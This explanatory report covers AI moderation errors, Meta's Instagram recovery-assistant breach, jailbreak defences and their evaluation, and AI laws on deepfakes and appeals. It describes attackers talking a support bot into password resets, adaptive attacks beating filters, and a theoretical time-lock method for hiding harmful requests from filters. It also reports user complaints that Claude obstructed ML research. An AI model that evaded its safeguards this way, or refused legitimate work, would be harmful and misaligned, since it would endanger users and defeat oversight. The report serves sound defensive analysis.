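The published averages also depend on who decided what counted as a mistake. Meta said in March that it would compare its AI with its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers misread a dialect, an AI that misreads it in the same way will appear to be correct. Meta has also told employees to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, heise reports. It is unclear which model produced the averages, so they may not apply to the one now in use.

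Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that Meta was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. Meta pointed out that its users can appeal, and it had said in March that people would make the final decision on appeals against losing an account. That could be consistent with Constantin's report if an AI handles most appeals before any person sees them. Appeals should catch some wrongful removals, but a second model is unlikely to correct an error that it would have made itself, whatever rights of appeal the law provides.

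### When the AI can change an account

After Meta connected an AI support assistant to Instagram's account recovery process, a stranger could gain access to someone's private messages. This harm can't be reversed in the way a platform can restore a wrongly deleted post, because the stranger has already read the messages.

Meta had reasons to automate account recovery. Krebs on Security (2026) cites a security blog's report of users waiting weeks to recover locked accounts. According to *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), Meta says its automated agents led to a 30% increase in a year in the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts. Quick help is valuable to people who have lost an account to a hacker or a faulty moderator.

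In March 2026, Meta announced the assistant, which was meant to help people "resolve account problems" (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*). In the same announcement, Meta promoted AI as a way to prevent account takeovers. According to an excerpt in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety*, the AI could notice a suspicious combination of changes that each looked harmless to a human reviewer.

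Attackers instead asked the assistant for help with other people's accounts and got what they needed to reset the passwords. They took over the Obama White House's dormant account and posted insults about President Trump. They also hijacked a senior Space Force official's account, where they posted pro-Iran messages, and the accounts of companies including Sephora. Some wanted the usernames themselves, because short ones can sell for a lot of money. According to Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), owners of connected Facebook or Threads accounts may have lost control of those too.

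Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the AI support tool worked as intended, but that a bug stopped separate software from checking that the email address in each request belonged to the account. If that is correct, making the model better at spotting liars would not have fixed the problem, and an ordinary web form that relied on the same check could have failed too.

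Willison (2026) blamed the design, because Meta had let a chatbot take someone through the whole recovery process. This criticism fits Meta's explanation. A model can't reliably tell an owner from an impostor by what they type, so the decision depended entirely on a check outside the model, and that check was broken. The case resembles the "confused deputy" from the discussion of prompt injection, although the attackers didn't need to hide an instruction or defeat any safety training.

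Customer support staff can be tricked too. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared them with chatbots and expected many more such attacks as platforms let chatbots handle account recovery. A second login step, such as a code sent by text message, would probably have stopped this attack, since the hackers said their method failed on accounts with that protection.

### How many accounts were taken over?

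News reports gave two totals, 20,225 and about 34,000, which count different things. The lower one is the total number of people affected that Meta reported in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). According to the letter to Nebraska, Meta counted users as affected if someone had reset their password through the tool, their account had no second login step, and an outsider had probably entered it.

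Meta calls its figure of 20,225 accounts an upper bound, because some of the people who reset a password and logged in may have been the real owners. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* gives the same caveat. An early report, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, described the number as "at least 20,225", but by Meta's definition it should be "at most".

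The higher total comes from internal Meta documents seen by Isaac and Tan, which list roughly 34,000 accounts as affected and about 20,000 of those as breached. Attackers changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts. The 20,225 therefore appears to be a more exact count of the breached accounts, which the 34,000 already includes. Neither Meta's letters nor the newspaper's account explains what happened to the remaining 14,000 or so. Someone may have started or completed a password reset on those accounts but been unable to log in. That would fit Meta's criteria, but it is a guess.

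Both totals could leave out earlier victims. Meta dates the exposure from 17 April to 31 May, just over six weeks. Hackers messaging each other on Telegram said the flaw had existed for several months, according to a report by the news site 404 Media that Tangermann cites. The hackers may have exaggerated, and the assistant had been public only since March.

Meta told Nebraska that it had disabled the support tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and required the affected users to verify their identity. It promised to fix the email check before restoring the tool, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. According to the internal documents, Meta paused only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password, and left its other AI support products running.

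## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Developers use several layers of defence because each layer misses some attacks. The best-tested filters now block the great majority of jailbreaks in one narrow field, information about weapons of mass destruction, and rarely get in the way of ordinary users. Most other published defences failed once researchers tailored their attacks to them. Whether imperfect layers are good enough depends mainly on how much harm one successful attack can do.

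### Safety training on its own

Safety training deals with the most common case, a user who asks openly for something harmful. It adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer. Good training is probably a large part of why Claude 4 Sonnet resisted the reasoning-model attackers so much better than DeepSeek-V3 did.

Safety training protects less against a prepared attack. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 5,681 jailbreak attempts aimed at chemical-weapons questions, after discarding attempts that failed on a model without safety training. Claude's safety training stopped only 14% of the 5,681. Training a model to rank its instructions also gives only partial protection against prompt injection.

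### Filters trained on written rules

Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, then added two guard models to Claude, one to check the prompt and one to check the answer. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explanations of school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. An LLM without safety training wrote examples of permitted and forbidden questions and answers, and software translated and reworded them for variety. The researchers trained the guards on these examples, so Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the list and generating new data.

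The output guard works while the answer is still appearing. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Its training minimises

λ × (error in predicting the next token) + Σ (error in predicting y from the first t tokens)

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, the sum runs over every position t, and λ is a weight. The sum teaches the guard to recognise a harmful answer early, and the other term keeps it close to an ordinary language model. Users don't have to wait for a finished answer before they start reading, but the guard can't take back what they have already read.

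Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a success. An estimated 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. They submitted 113 reports, but none contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. One report seemed to succeed only because a software fault let up to 128 tokens through after the guard had flagged the output.

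The early version also refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. An improved version, which used smaller guards and many more examples of permitted content, cut the success rate of the 5,681 attempts from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate in 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation. The paid attackers never tried to beat this version, so the success rate of under 5% applies only to a fixed set of attempts.

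A smaller comparison covered each layer of the early version, using a sample of the paid attackers' prompts. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and safety training lowered this only to about 14%. With the input guard the rate was 2%, and with both guards it was 0.5%. All these rates are low partly because the attackers had often reworded a question until it no longer asked for anything very dangerous.

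### The cheaper 2026 version

An answer can look harmless to a guard that doesn't see the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built a guard that reads the question and answer together. It resisted attacks better but cost 50% more to run, so they looked for ways to avoid using it on every conversation.

Their main saving came from a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the activations the chatbot has already computed. Its estimate is

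P(harmful) = σ(W · ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. For one model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard with four billion parameters. In the final system the probe watches every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger guard. The system then combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the guard.

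The table compares four designs. A serious failure means that an attack obtained answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious failures found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
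| Small guard first, larger guard if needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the best-supported result. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction relative to the most expensive design in the table. Compared with the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the rebuilt version of that design costs as much as the original did, the final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the chatbot.

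The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but most of that drop must come from something other than the new architecture, because the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073%.

The evidence that the final system is harder to beat is encouraging but limited. If it were as weak as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious failures on average, and testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in an estimated 1,736 hours. But experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-guard design above it in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

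Combining a probe with a separate guard also reduces the problem of correlated failures, which NIST warned about. The probe and the guard ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two separate guards did, which suggests that they detect different signs of harm.

All of this concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, but many have innocent reasons to quote insults, write about abuse or ask for advice on it, so a harassment filter with equally low error rates would probably be much harder to build.

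### Refusing harmless requests

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, or 500,000 in a billion. Some of those refusals are correct, so the number of harmless requests blocked is lower. But the refusals don't affect all users equally. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters' extra refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry. If 0.5% of all requests concerned chemistry or biology, and every refusal fell on them, one in ten of those requests would be refused at the same overall rate.

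How often a guard model wrongly flags harmless text also depends on the test. One model in Kanwat's October 2026 study flagged 5.9% of ordinary harmless texts, but 51.5% of harmless requests chosen because guard models tend to misjudge them. A company that reports only the rate for ordinary texts can have a filter that many nurses, chemists or crime writers find unusable.

Users who are refused too often can leave. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) describes complaints in November that Claude was working against people doing machine-learning research. One of these users, Pietro Schirano, said he had built a tool that sent his work to competing models. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades answers about AI research when serving them, but said it had limited some of the newest model's research skills in training. These are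 anecdotes, and they mostly don't concern harmful content, but they show a disadvantage of leaving an ability out of a model. Leaving it out protects against jailbreaks better than a refusal does, because there is less to extract, but legitimate users lose the ability too and may not know why.

### Whole conversations and unfinished answers

Checking each message separately can miss gradual escalation, so a guard may need to read the whole conversation. If it rereads everything after each of n turns, it reads

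1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

turns in total. For a conversation of ten turns that is 55, compared with ten if it reads each turn once. Providers can store some of the earlier computation, but long conversations still cost more to check.

Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, tried to cut computing costs by training three guard models on a plain list of the user's messages, without the chatbot's replies. This shortened the average conversation from about 3,100 tokens to about 175. Qwen3Guard caught 93.8% of multi-turn jailbreaks, up from 54.9% when trained on full conversations. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard fell from 99.0% to 87.8% at best, and LlamaGuard from 75.1% to 24.5%. Qwen3Guard caught only about a third of the attacks when Kim formatted the list differently, so a developer can't assume the saving is safe without testing the exact combination of guard and format.

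A guard can also check an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) divides the answer into short claims, usually sentences. If the guard rates a claim as too risky, the software deletes it and has the model write another. A user might therefore get a safe answer instead of a refusal, but each rewrite adds a delay.

Their method comes with a statistical guarantee,

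P(risk ≤ r) ≥ 1 − δ

where r is a limit calculated from test data and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With δ = 0.05, for example, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. But Kang and colleagues define risk as one minus the guard's own probability that the answer is safe. If the guard is confidently wrong about a harmful answer, the risk counts as low. The mathematics behind the rewriting method also assumes that one unsafe claim makes the whole answer unsafe. An answer that quotes a false claim in order to correct it can break that assumption.

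### Accounts, reviewers and permissions

Account monitoring addresses repeated attempts, which filters handle badly because they judge one request or conversation at a time. Persistent attackers leave a record of their attempts, and a few repeat users can cause much of the harm, as in the study of Grok's images. Anthropic's testers could keep trying after the filters had blocked them several times. If a provider instead closed each account after 100 attempts, making 198,000 attempts would take nearly 2,000 accounts.

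That arithmetic helps only until somebody finds a method that works, because others can then copy it on their first attempt. Account suspensions also didn't stop the US government's investigators. Monitoring requires storing and examining private conversations, and it can lock out a researcher or novelist whose work resembles an attack. Monitoring also doesn't cover open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

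Human review is most useful where meaning depends on language or context, because people recognise implicit hate and disguised messages that guard models miss. It takes time and money, and it distresses the reviewers. They also see only what the software passes on to them.

Strict limits on what a model may do reduce the damage after an attack has succeeded. An assistant that can read email but not send or delete it can't forward a user's messages to a stranger, even if an attacker plants an instruction to do so. The best evidence for this is the logic of the design and failures like the one at Instagram, where an ordinary check on an email address would have protected accounts if it had worked. But these limits make assistants less useful, since people want assistants that can act for them, and asking for approval at every step wears users out. Limits on actions also can't prevent harm from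 the text itself, such as a threat or a false health claim, and an AI moderator limited to "allow" or "remove" can still choose wrongly.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Most of these tests used attacks that existed before the defence did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead adapted their attacks to twelve published defences. For each defence, they chose a general attack method that seemed likely to work and improved it using feedback from the defence.

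| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---:|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | 71% for one, over 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks that attackers aren't meant to know about | 2 | 76–95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Attacks succeeded far less often in the usual tests. The success rate on a standard set of attacks was as low as 1% against two of the prompt-based defences, and the reported rate for one of the trained models was 2%. A low success rate for known attacks mainly shows that a defence can handle those attacks, which its developers may have used to build it.

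More than 500 people also competed to break some of the defences. Collectively, they succeeded on every one of a selection of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded on 69% of them. Testing with software alone can therefore miss weaknesses that people will find.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could be beaten, so they put no tight limit on computing power. Their automated search also had access to each filter's confidence scores, which most real attackers don't. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would succeed, and the researchers warn against using them to rank the defences. They still consider filters worth having, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

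Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which weren't among the twelve defences, did much better against people paid to adapt their attacks. Three of the filters that Nasr and colleagues beat were small models of an older type, trained on known attacks, while Anthropic's were much larger and covered a single subject. The people attacking Anthropic's system could see whether it blocked them, but not by what margin. Any of these differences could help explain the better result, but no published test separates their effects.

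Kanwat's study shows the same pattern within one experiment. It tried to repair a guard model with three billion parameters that outsiders could trick into approving harmful text. During training, the target score for each text was

max(score of the whole text, highest score of any part)

with all scores taken from the original guard. Harmless material elsewhere in the text could then no longer cancel out a harmful passage. Training cut the success of attacks that the guard had never seen from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. It hardly changed how the guard judged ordinary texts. A simpler filter that looked for known signs of the attack still let 23% through and flagged 59% of harmless documents that contained similar signs.

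Kanwat then gave an automated search up to 300 tries per text and access to the guard's score. The search beat the trained guard on 47 of 50 texts. On 26 of those 47, it could also succeed without the kind of attack the training had covered, so the training had left other weaknesses. Adding protected markers around the text reduced the search's successes to 34 of 50.

The low figures of 0.8% to 1.6% exclude harmful texts that the guard misses even when nobody is attacking it, and it missed more than half of the harmful texts in a general sample, both before and after training. The same training had a worse side effect on another guard, Llama Guard 3, which wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless texts that resembled the attack before training and 22.5% after.

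### A theorem about filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, nobody can build a perfect filter that has much less computing time than the model and no access to the model's internals. A series of broken filters could not have proved this. Filters are usually weaker than the model because running a second model as large as the first would double the cost.

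The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These seal a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation that extra computers can't speed up. In the best-known version, the sender picks two large prime numbers, p and q, multiplies them to get n, and chooses a number r. The key to the message is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

which means the remainder when r^(2ᵗ) is divided by n. Someone who knows only n has to square r over and over, t times in a row. The sender knows p and q and can take a shortcut, by first working out e = 2ᵗ mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then rᵉ mod n.

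If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77 and e = 1,024 mod 60 = 4, so the sender gets the key, 2⁴ = 16, almost at once. Everyone else needs ten squarings. A real puzzle uses enormous primes and a very large t. Cryptographers believe there is no shortcut without the primes, but nobody has proved it.

A program can write harmless prompts by using a string of random bits to choose each word. An attacker replaces those bits with a puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's key. The model in the proof can recover the bits from the prompt, solve the puzzle and decrypt the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the replacement from random bits, so it can't distinguish the resulting prompt from a harmless one. Doing so would reveal something about the key without the work of solving the puzzle, which the assumption rules out.

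Ball and colleagues also show that rewriting prompts doesn't always help, and that checking answers can fail when the harm is hard to judge. Their example is a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter with far more computing time can fail.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that today's chatbots are among them. The model in the proof solves hidden puzzles because Ball and colleagues designed it to, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that "theoretical" flaws have become real before, and cite an Ethereum contract weakness that people had regarded as an edge case before thieves used it to steal over $60 million in 2016.

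The theorem also rules out only a perfect filter, so a weaker one may still catch nearly everything that people actually send. It doesn't cover defences that monitor a model's internal activations, such as Anthropic's probe. A model that has decrypted a harmful request must represent it somewhere in those activations, where a probe might detect it. A filter on the output also remains possible where a harmful answer is easy to recognise, as with an open threat. Ball and colleagues conclude that a model needs good judgement of its own, because outside filters can't supply it. That is a serious warning for a company that buys a model it can't inspect, but a developer that controls both the model and its filters has more options.

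### How much protection is enough?

One view is that layers which make attacks slower and less reliable are enough for most harms. Someone who wants to insult a classmate can write the insult unaided, so a chatbot that refuses 99 times in 100 contributes little. The ACL 2026 pipeline study partly supports this view, since filters made an attack take more work even when they didn't stop it. Attacks can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that disguise a request and its answer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

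For the gravest harms, even rare failures may be unacceptable. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 10,000 attempts would produce about ten successes. A platform can clean up ten abusive messages, but ten usable plans for a biological weapon could be a catastrophe. Lowering the chance to one in a million would reduce the expected number to 0.01, but showing that a system is that safe would be very hard. If n independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n, so they would need about three million attempts without a success.

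People who hold these two views disagree partly about what an attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they expect a beginner to need reliable answers at many steps. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project had ten steps, each with an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer and no second attempts, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But someone with training may need help with only one step, and the US government's investigators obtained viable plans without any method that worked on every question.

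Anthropic acted on the stricter view in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had published the strongest results for such classifiers in January. Those results are compatible with the pause, because a more capable model provides more harmful help each time a classifier fails, so an error rate that was tolerable for one model may be too high for the next.

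Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers choose and how they test them. But the passage about the classifiers gives no failure rate, so outsiders can't tell from it how far the classifiers fell short or what would end the pause. According to the passage, the decision delayed some launches, and Amodei called such delays costly. Johnson reports that Amodei hopes to persuade other companies to support a wider slowdown. Until they do, users whom Anthropic turns away out of caution can go to a competitor that has made no such promise.

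## What does the law require of developers and platforms?

Some laws require companies to prevent or remove harmful content. Others govern how platforms moderate, for example by giving users a right to appeal. A platform can obey one kind of law and break the other. For example, a platform that deletes every reported picture within an hour but ignores complaints about mistakes meets any removal deadline but still violates EU law on appeals.

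### The EU ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

For adults, the ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activities without that person's explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions under which a provider, the company that puts a system on the market, breaks the ban. In simplified form they are

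A or (B and not C)

where A means that making such material is the system's intended purpose, B that the system's design makes it a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and C that adequate safeguards reliably prevent it and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

An app advertised as able to undress people in photos meets condition A, so adding safeguards would not make it legal. For a general image generator such as Grok, legality depends on conditions B and C. Condition B is easy to show if plain requests repeatedly work. Jailbreaks are harder to judge. The provider has to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which probably includes methods that are already public, but the law sets no failure rate at which safeguards count as unreliable. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

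The ban may not cover much of what Grok produced in January, because a picture of someone in a bikini does not necessarily show intimate parts or explicit activity. A few steps of retraining can remove an open-weight model's refusals, and it is unclear whether that counts as a "significant" modification.

People who use a banned system break the rule only if they use it to make such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use, so national criminal law will probably have to deal with most private offenders.

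National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky notes, it is whichever is lower. An app maker with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most

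0.07 × €2 million = €140,000

On the first day of the ban, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but many of these sites operate from outside the EU, where fines are hard to collect, so pressure on app stores and search engines may achieve more than fines.

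### Testing the most capable models

The AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the AI Office started enforcing the Act a year later, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced.

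Tests have to reflect the state of the art. A developer who tested only against old, fixed jailbreaks would struggle to defend that choice, since adaptive attackers have beaten most published defences. But the Act sets no maximum attack success rate.

Developers can show that they comply by using a voluntary code of practice, which requires them always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fake nudes and harassment are not on that list, though developers also have to look for other systemic risks. The testing duties are therefore likely to do more to address weapons risks than the abuse of private individuals.

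Providers must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. This can help platforms recognise fakes, but it doesn't prevent people from making them.

### Deadlines for removing intimate images

Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act of 2025 has required platforms that host users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Act covers AI fakes as well as real photos, and makes it a crime to publish either without consent. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule. Because the definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, most bikini pictures probably fall outside this law too.

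The Act protects a platform from lawsuits if it removes a lawful picture in good faith, and it gives the person who posted the picture no procedure for objecting. Platforms therefore have good reason to remove anything doubtful. Someone who wants a harmless picture taken down could exploit this by filing a false request, especially if software handles the requests and nobody checks them.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK now also has a 48-hour rule, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and connected 50 of them with deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. That broad count includes politicians whose portraits appeared beside links to nudification tools, and search results whose content may never have existed. The researchers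 found manipulated images still online for eight members, all women.

Shultz and colleagues object that EU law applies only after the harm is done and relies on victims to find and report the images. A 48-hour deadline has the same weakness, because the period begins only when someone complains. In 2025 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, proposed that more platforms use hash matching to detect known intimate images. Victims would then not have to report every copy, but they would still have to report new fakes.

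### Risk duties for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year how their services might spread illegal content or cause other serious harm. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. To prove a breach, the European Commission has to show that a platform assessed its risks badly or did too little about them, and one harmful post isn't enough to show this. If it proves a breach, the Commission can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

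In a case about scam adverts, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults Meta for not properly assessing tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated endorsements by public figures. It also criticises Meta's tools for reporting scams and its measures against fake accounts. The suggested remedies include adequate training and resources for human reviewers, which may be hard to reconcile with Meta's plan to rely on fewer of them. The findings are preliminary, and Meta can still reply.

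Shultz and colleagues point out that the DSA's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most deepfake pornography is on small sites. The UK's Online Safety Act also covers smaller services. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) sets out the main duties for services where users share content. These services must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering the worst kinds, including intimate-image abuse, and remove illegal content quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

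The UK law treats an AI-made picture that a user posts on a social network like any other post. But Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that a chatbot is exempt if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Such a chatbot could encourage a teenager to self-harm without breaching the Act, although the same words posted on a social network could be illegal content.

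### Reasons and appeals when LLMs do the reviewing

The DSA allows platforms to use software to make the first decision about a post. If a platform removes the post or restricts the account, it must normally tell the user what it did, which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision.

An LLM can easily write such a notice, but its explanation may be fluent and still wrong. If the model misclassifies a joke as a threat, the notice may clearly explain why threats are forbidden without identifying the words that led to the error. The user then has little information on which to base an appeal.

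Online platforms, except the smallest companies, must also offer free appeals. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these appeals, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". People who reported a post can also appeal if the platform leaves it up, so the rule covers missed abuse as well as wrongful removals.

A platform would break this rule if it left an appeal against one LLM's decision entirely to another LLM. It is less clear whether a person who approves the model's recommendation after a few seconds is enough, because the DSA requires supervision but doesn't say how long a reviewer must spend or what they must read. In a meaningful check, the reviewer would at least look at the original post and its context, not just an LLM's summary.

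Human appeals need not be unaffordable, even on a platform that automates most removals. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025. Suppose users appealed against 1% of those removals and each appeal took a person five minutes:

1.12 million × 5 minutes ≈ 93,000 hours, or about 11,700 eight-hour days

That is about three days' work for each of TikTok's roughly 3,700 EU moderators. If users appealed 10% of removals, each moderator would have more than six weeks' work. The calculation leaves out appeals from people whose reports TikTok rejected, and some cases take much longer than five minutes.

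Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. Because appeals help only the users who make them, the DSA also requires platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break down their accuracy figures by the official languages of EU countries. This breakdown would show whether a system worked worse in Polish than in English, but it wouldn't cover the failures that Sabadin and colleagues measured in Arabic and Hindi, because neither is an official language of an EU country.

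### Where the Grok cases stand

The European Commission opened a DSA investigation into X's use of Grok on 26 January 2026, after the wave of sexualised images. It had still not decided the case on 3 December, when Vergnolle called the investigation a test of whether the EU can enforce the DSA at all. X had published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in the reports because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

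If the Commission accepts that argument, a platform could not avoid the duty by treating a built-in chatbot as a separate product. But a decision may take a long time. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach its preliminary findings on scam adverts. Vergnolle adds that the US administration is pressing European regulators to scale back enforcement of the DSA.

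Ofcom's investigation of X is also open. The regulator contacted X on 5 January and began a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that users who had not proved they were adults could view some age-restricted pornography, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed this, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without deciding whether X had broken the law. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X breached its duties on illegal content, it will issue provisional findings, and X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision.

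In June, the Labour MP Jess Asato announced that she was suing xAI for invasion of privacy, as ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026) reported. Her claim at London's High Court also alleges breaches of data protection law. The company, now called SpaceXSI, denied liability in a written defence dated 29 October, and the court has not yet ruled.

### Who is responsible?

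Asato's case depends on whether a developer is responsible for what users ask its model to make. Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that users made sexualised images of Asato, including a video of her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". SpaceXSI says it removed that video and other images that broke its terms. It argues that it did not breach data protection law, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

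There is a good case for blaming the user, who chooses the victim, usually knows whether that person agreed, and decides what to do with the picture. A developer often can't tell any of this from a photo and a request. In July, the company sued a man in the United States, alleging that he had used Grok to create child sexual abuse material. But action against individual users comes after the harm and would be a slow way to deal with millions of images.

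Asato replies that the company did much more than supply a neutral tool. She says the company admits that it built the model, rewrote users' requests to add graphic details, took images from across the internet and published the results from an account it controls. If it did rewrite the requests, its argument about who determined the prompts is much weaker, because its own software wrote part of them.

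SpaceXSI also argues that reasonable people would recognise the images it left online as fictitious and implausible, so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. An obvious fake reveals no facts about her body or life, but it can still humiliate her. The court will have to decide whether privacy law protects her from that humiliation.

Under the DSA, a platform that hosts users' posts is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it does. This defence is weaker for X in January, when Grok's own account was posting the pictures, than for an ordinary social network. Even when the defence applies, a large platform still has a separate duty to assess and reduce risks.

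The law can hold more than one party responsible. The EU ban already covers both providers and some users, and the DSA adds duties for platforms. Each party's share of the blame should depend on what it could control. When a plain request produces harmful content, much of the responsibility lies with the provider, which could have refused the request. Someone who defeats serious safeguards bears more of it, although the provider should still fix the weakness once it knows. If someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and runs it privately, the developer can no longer intervene, so the main question is whether it should have released the model in that form.

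Asato wants the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" that stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. SpaceXSI says she is not entitled to such an order. Blocking her name would not be enough, because a user can upload her photo without naming her. The company would probably have to compare faces in uploaded photos with hers, which would mean running face recognition on pictures of many other people.
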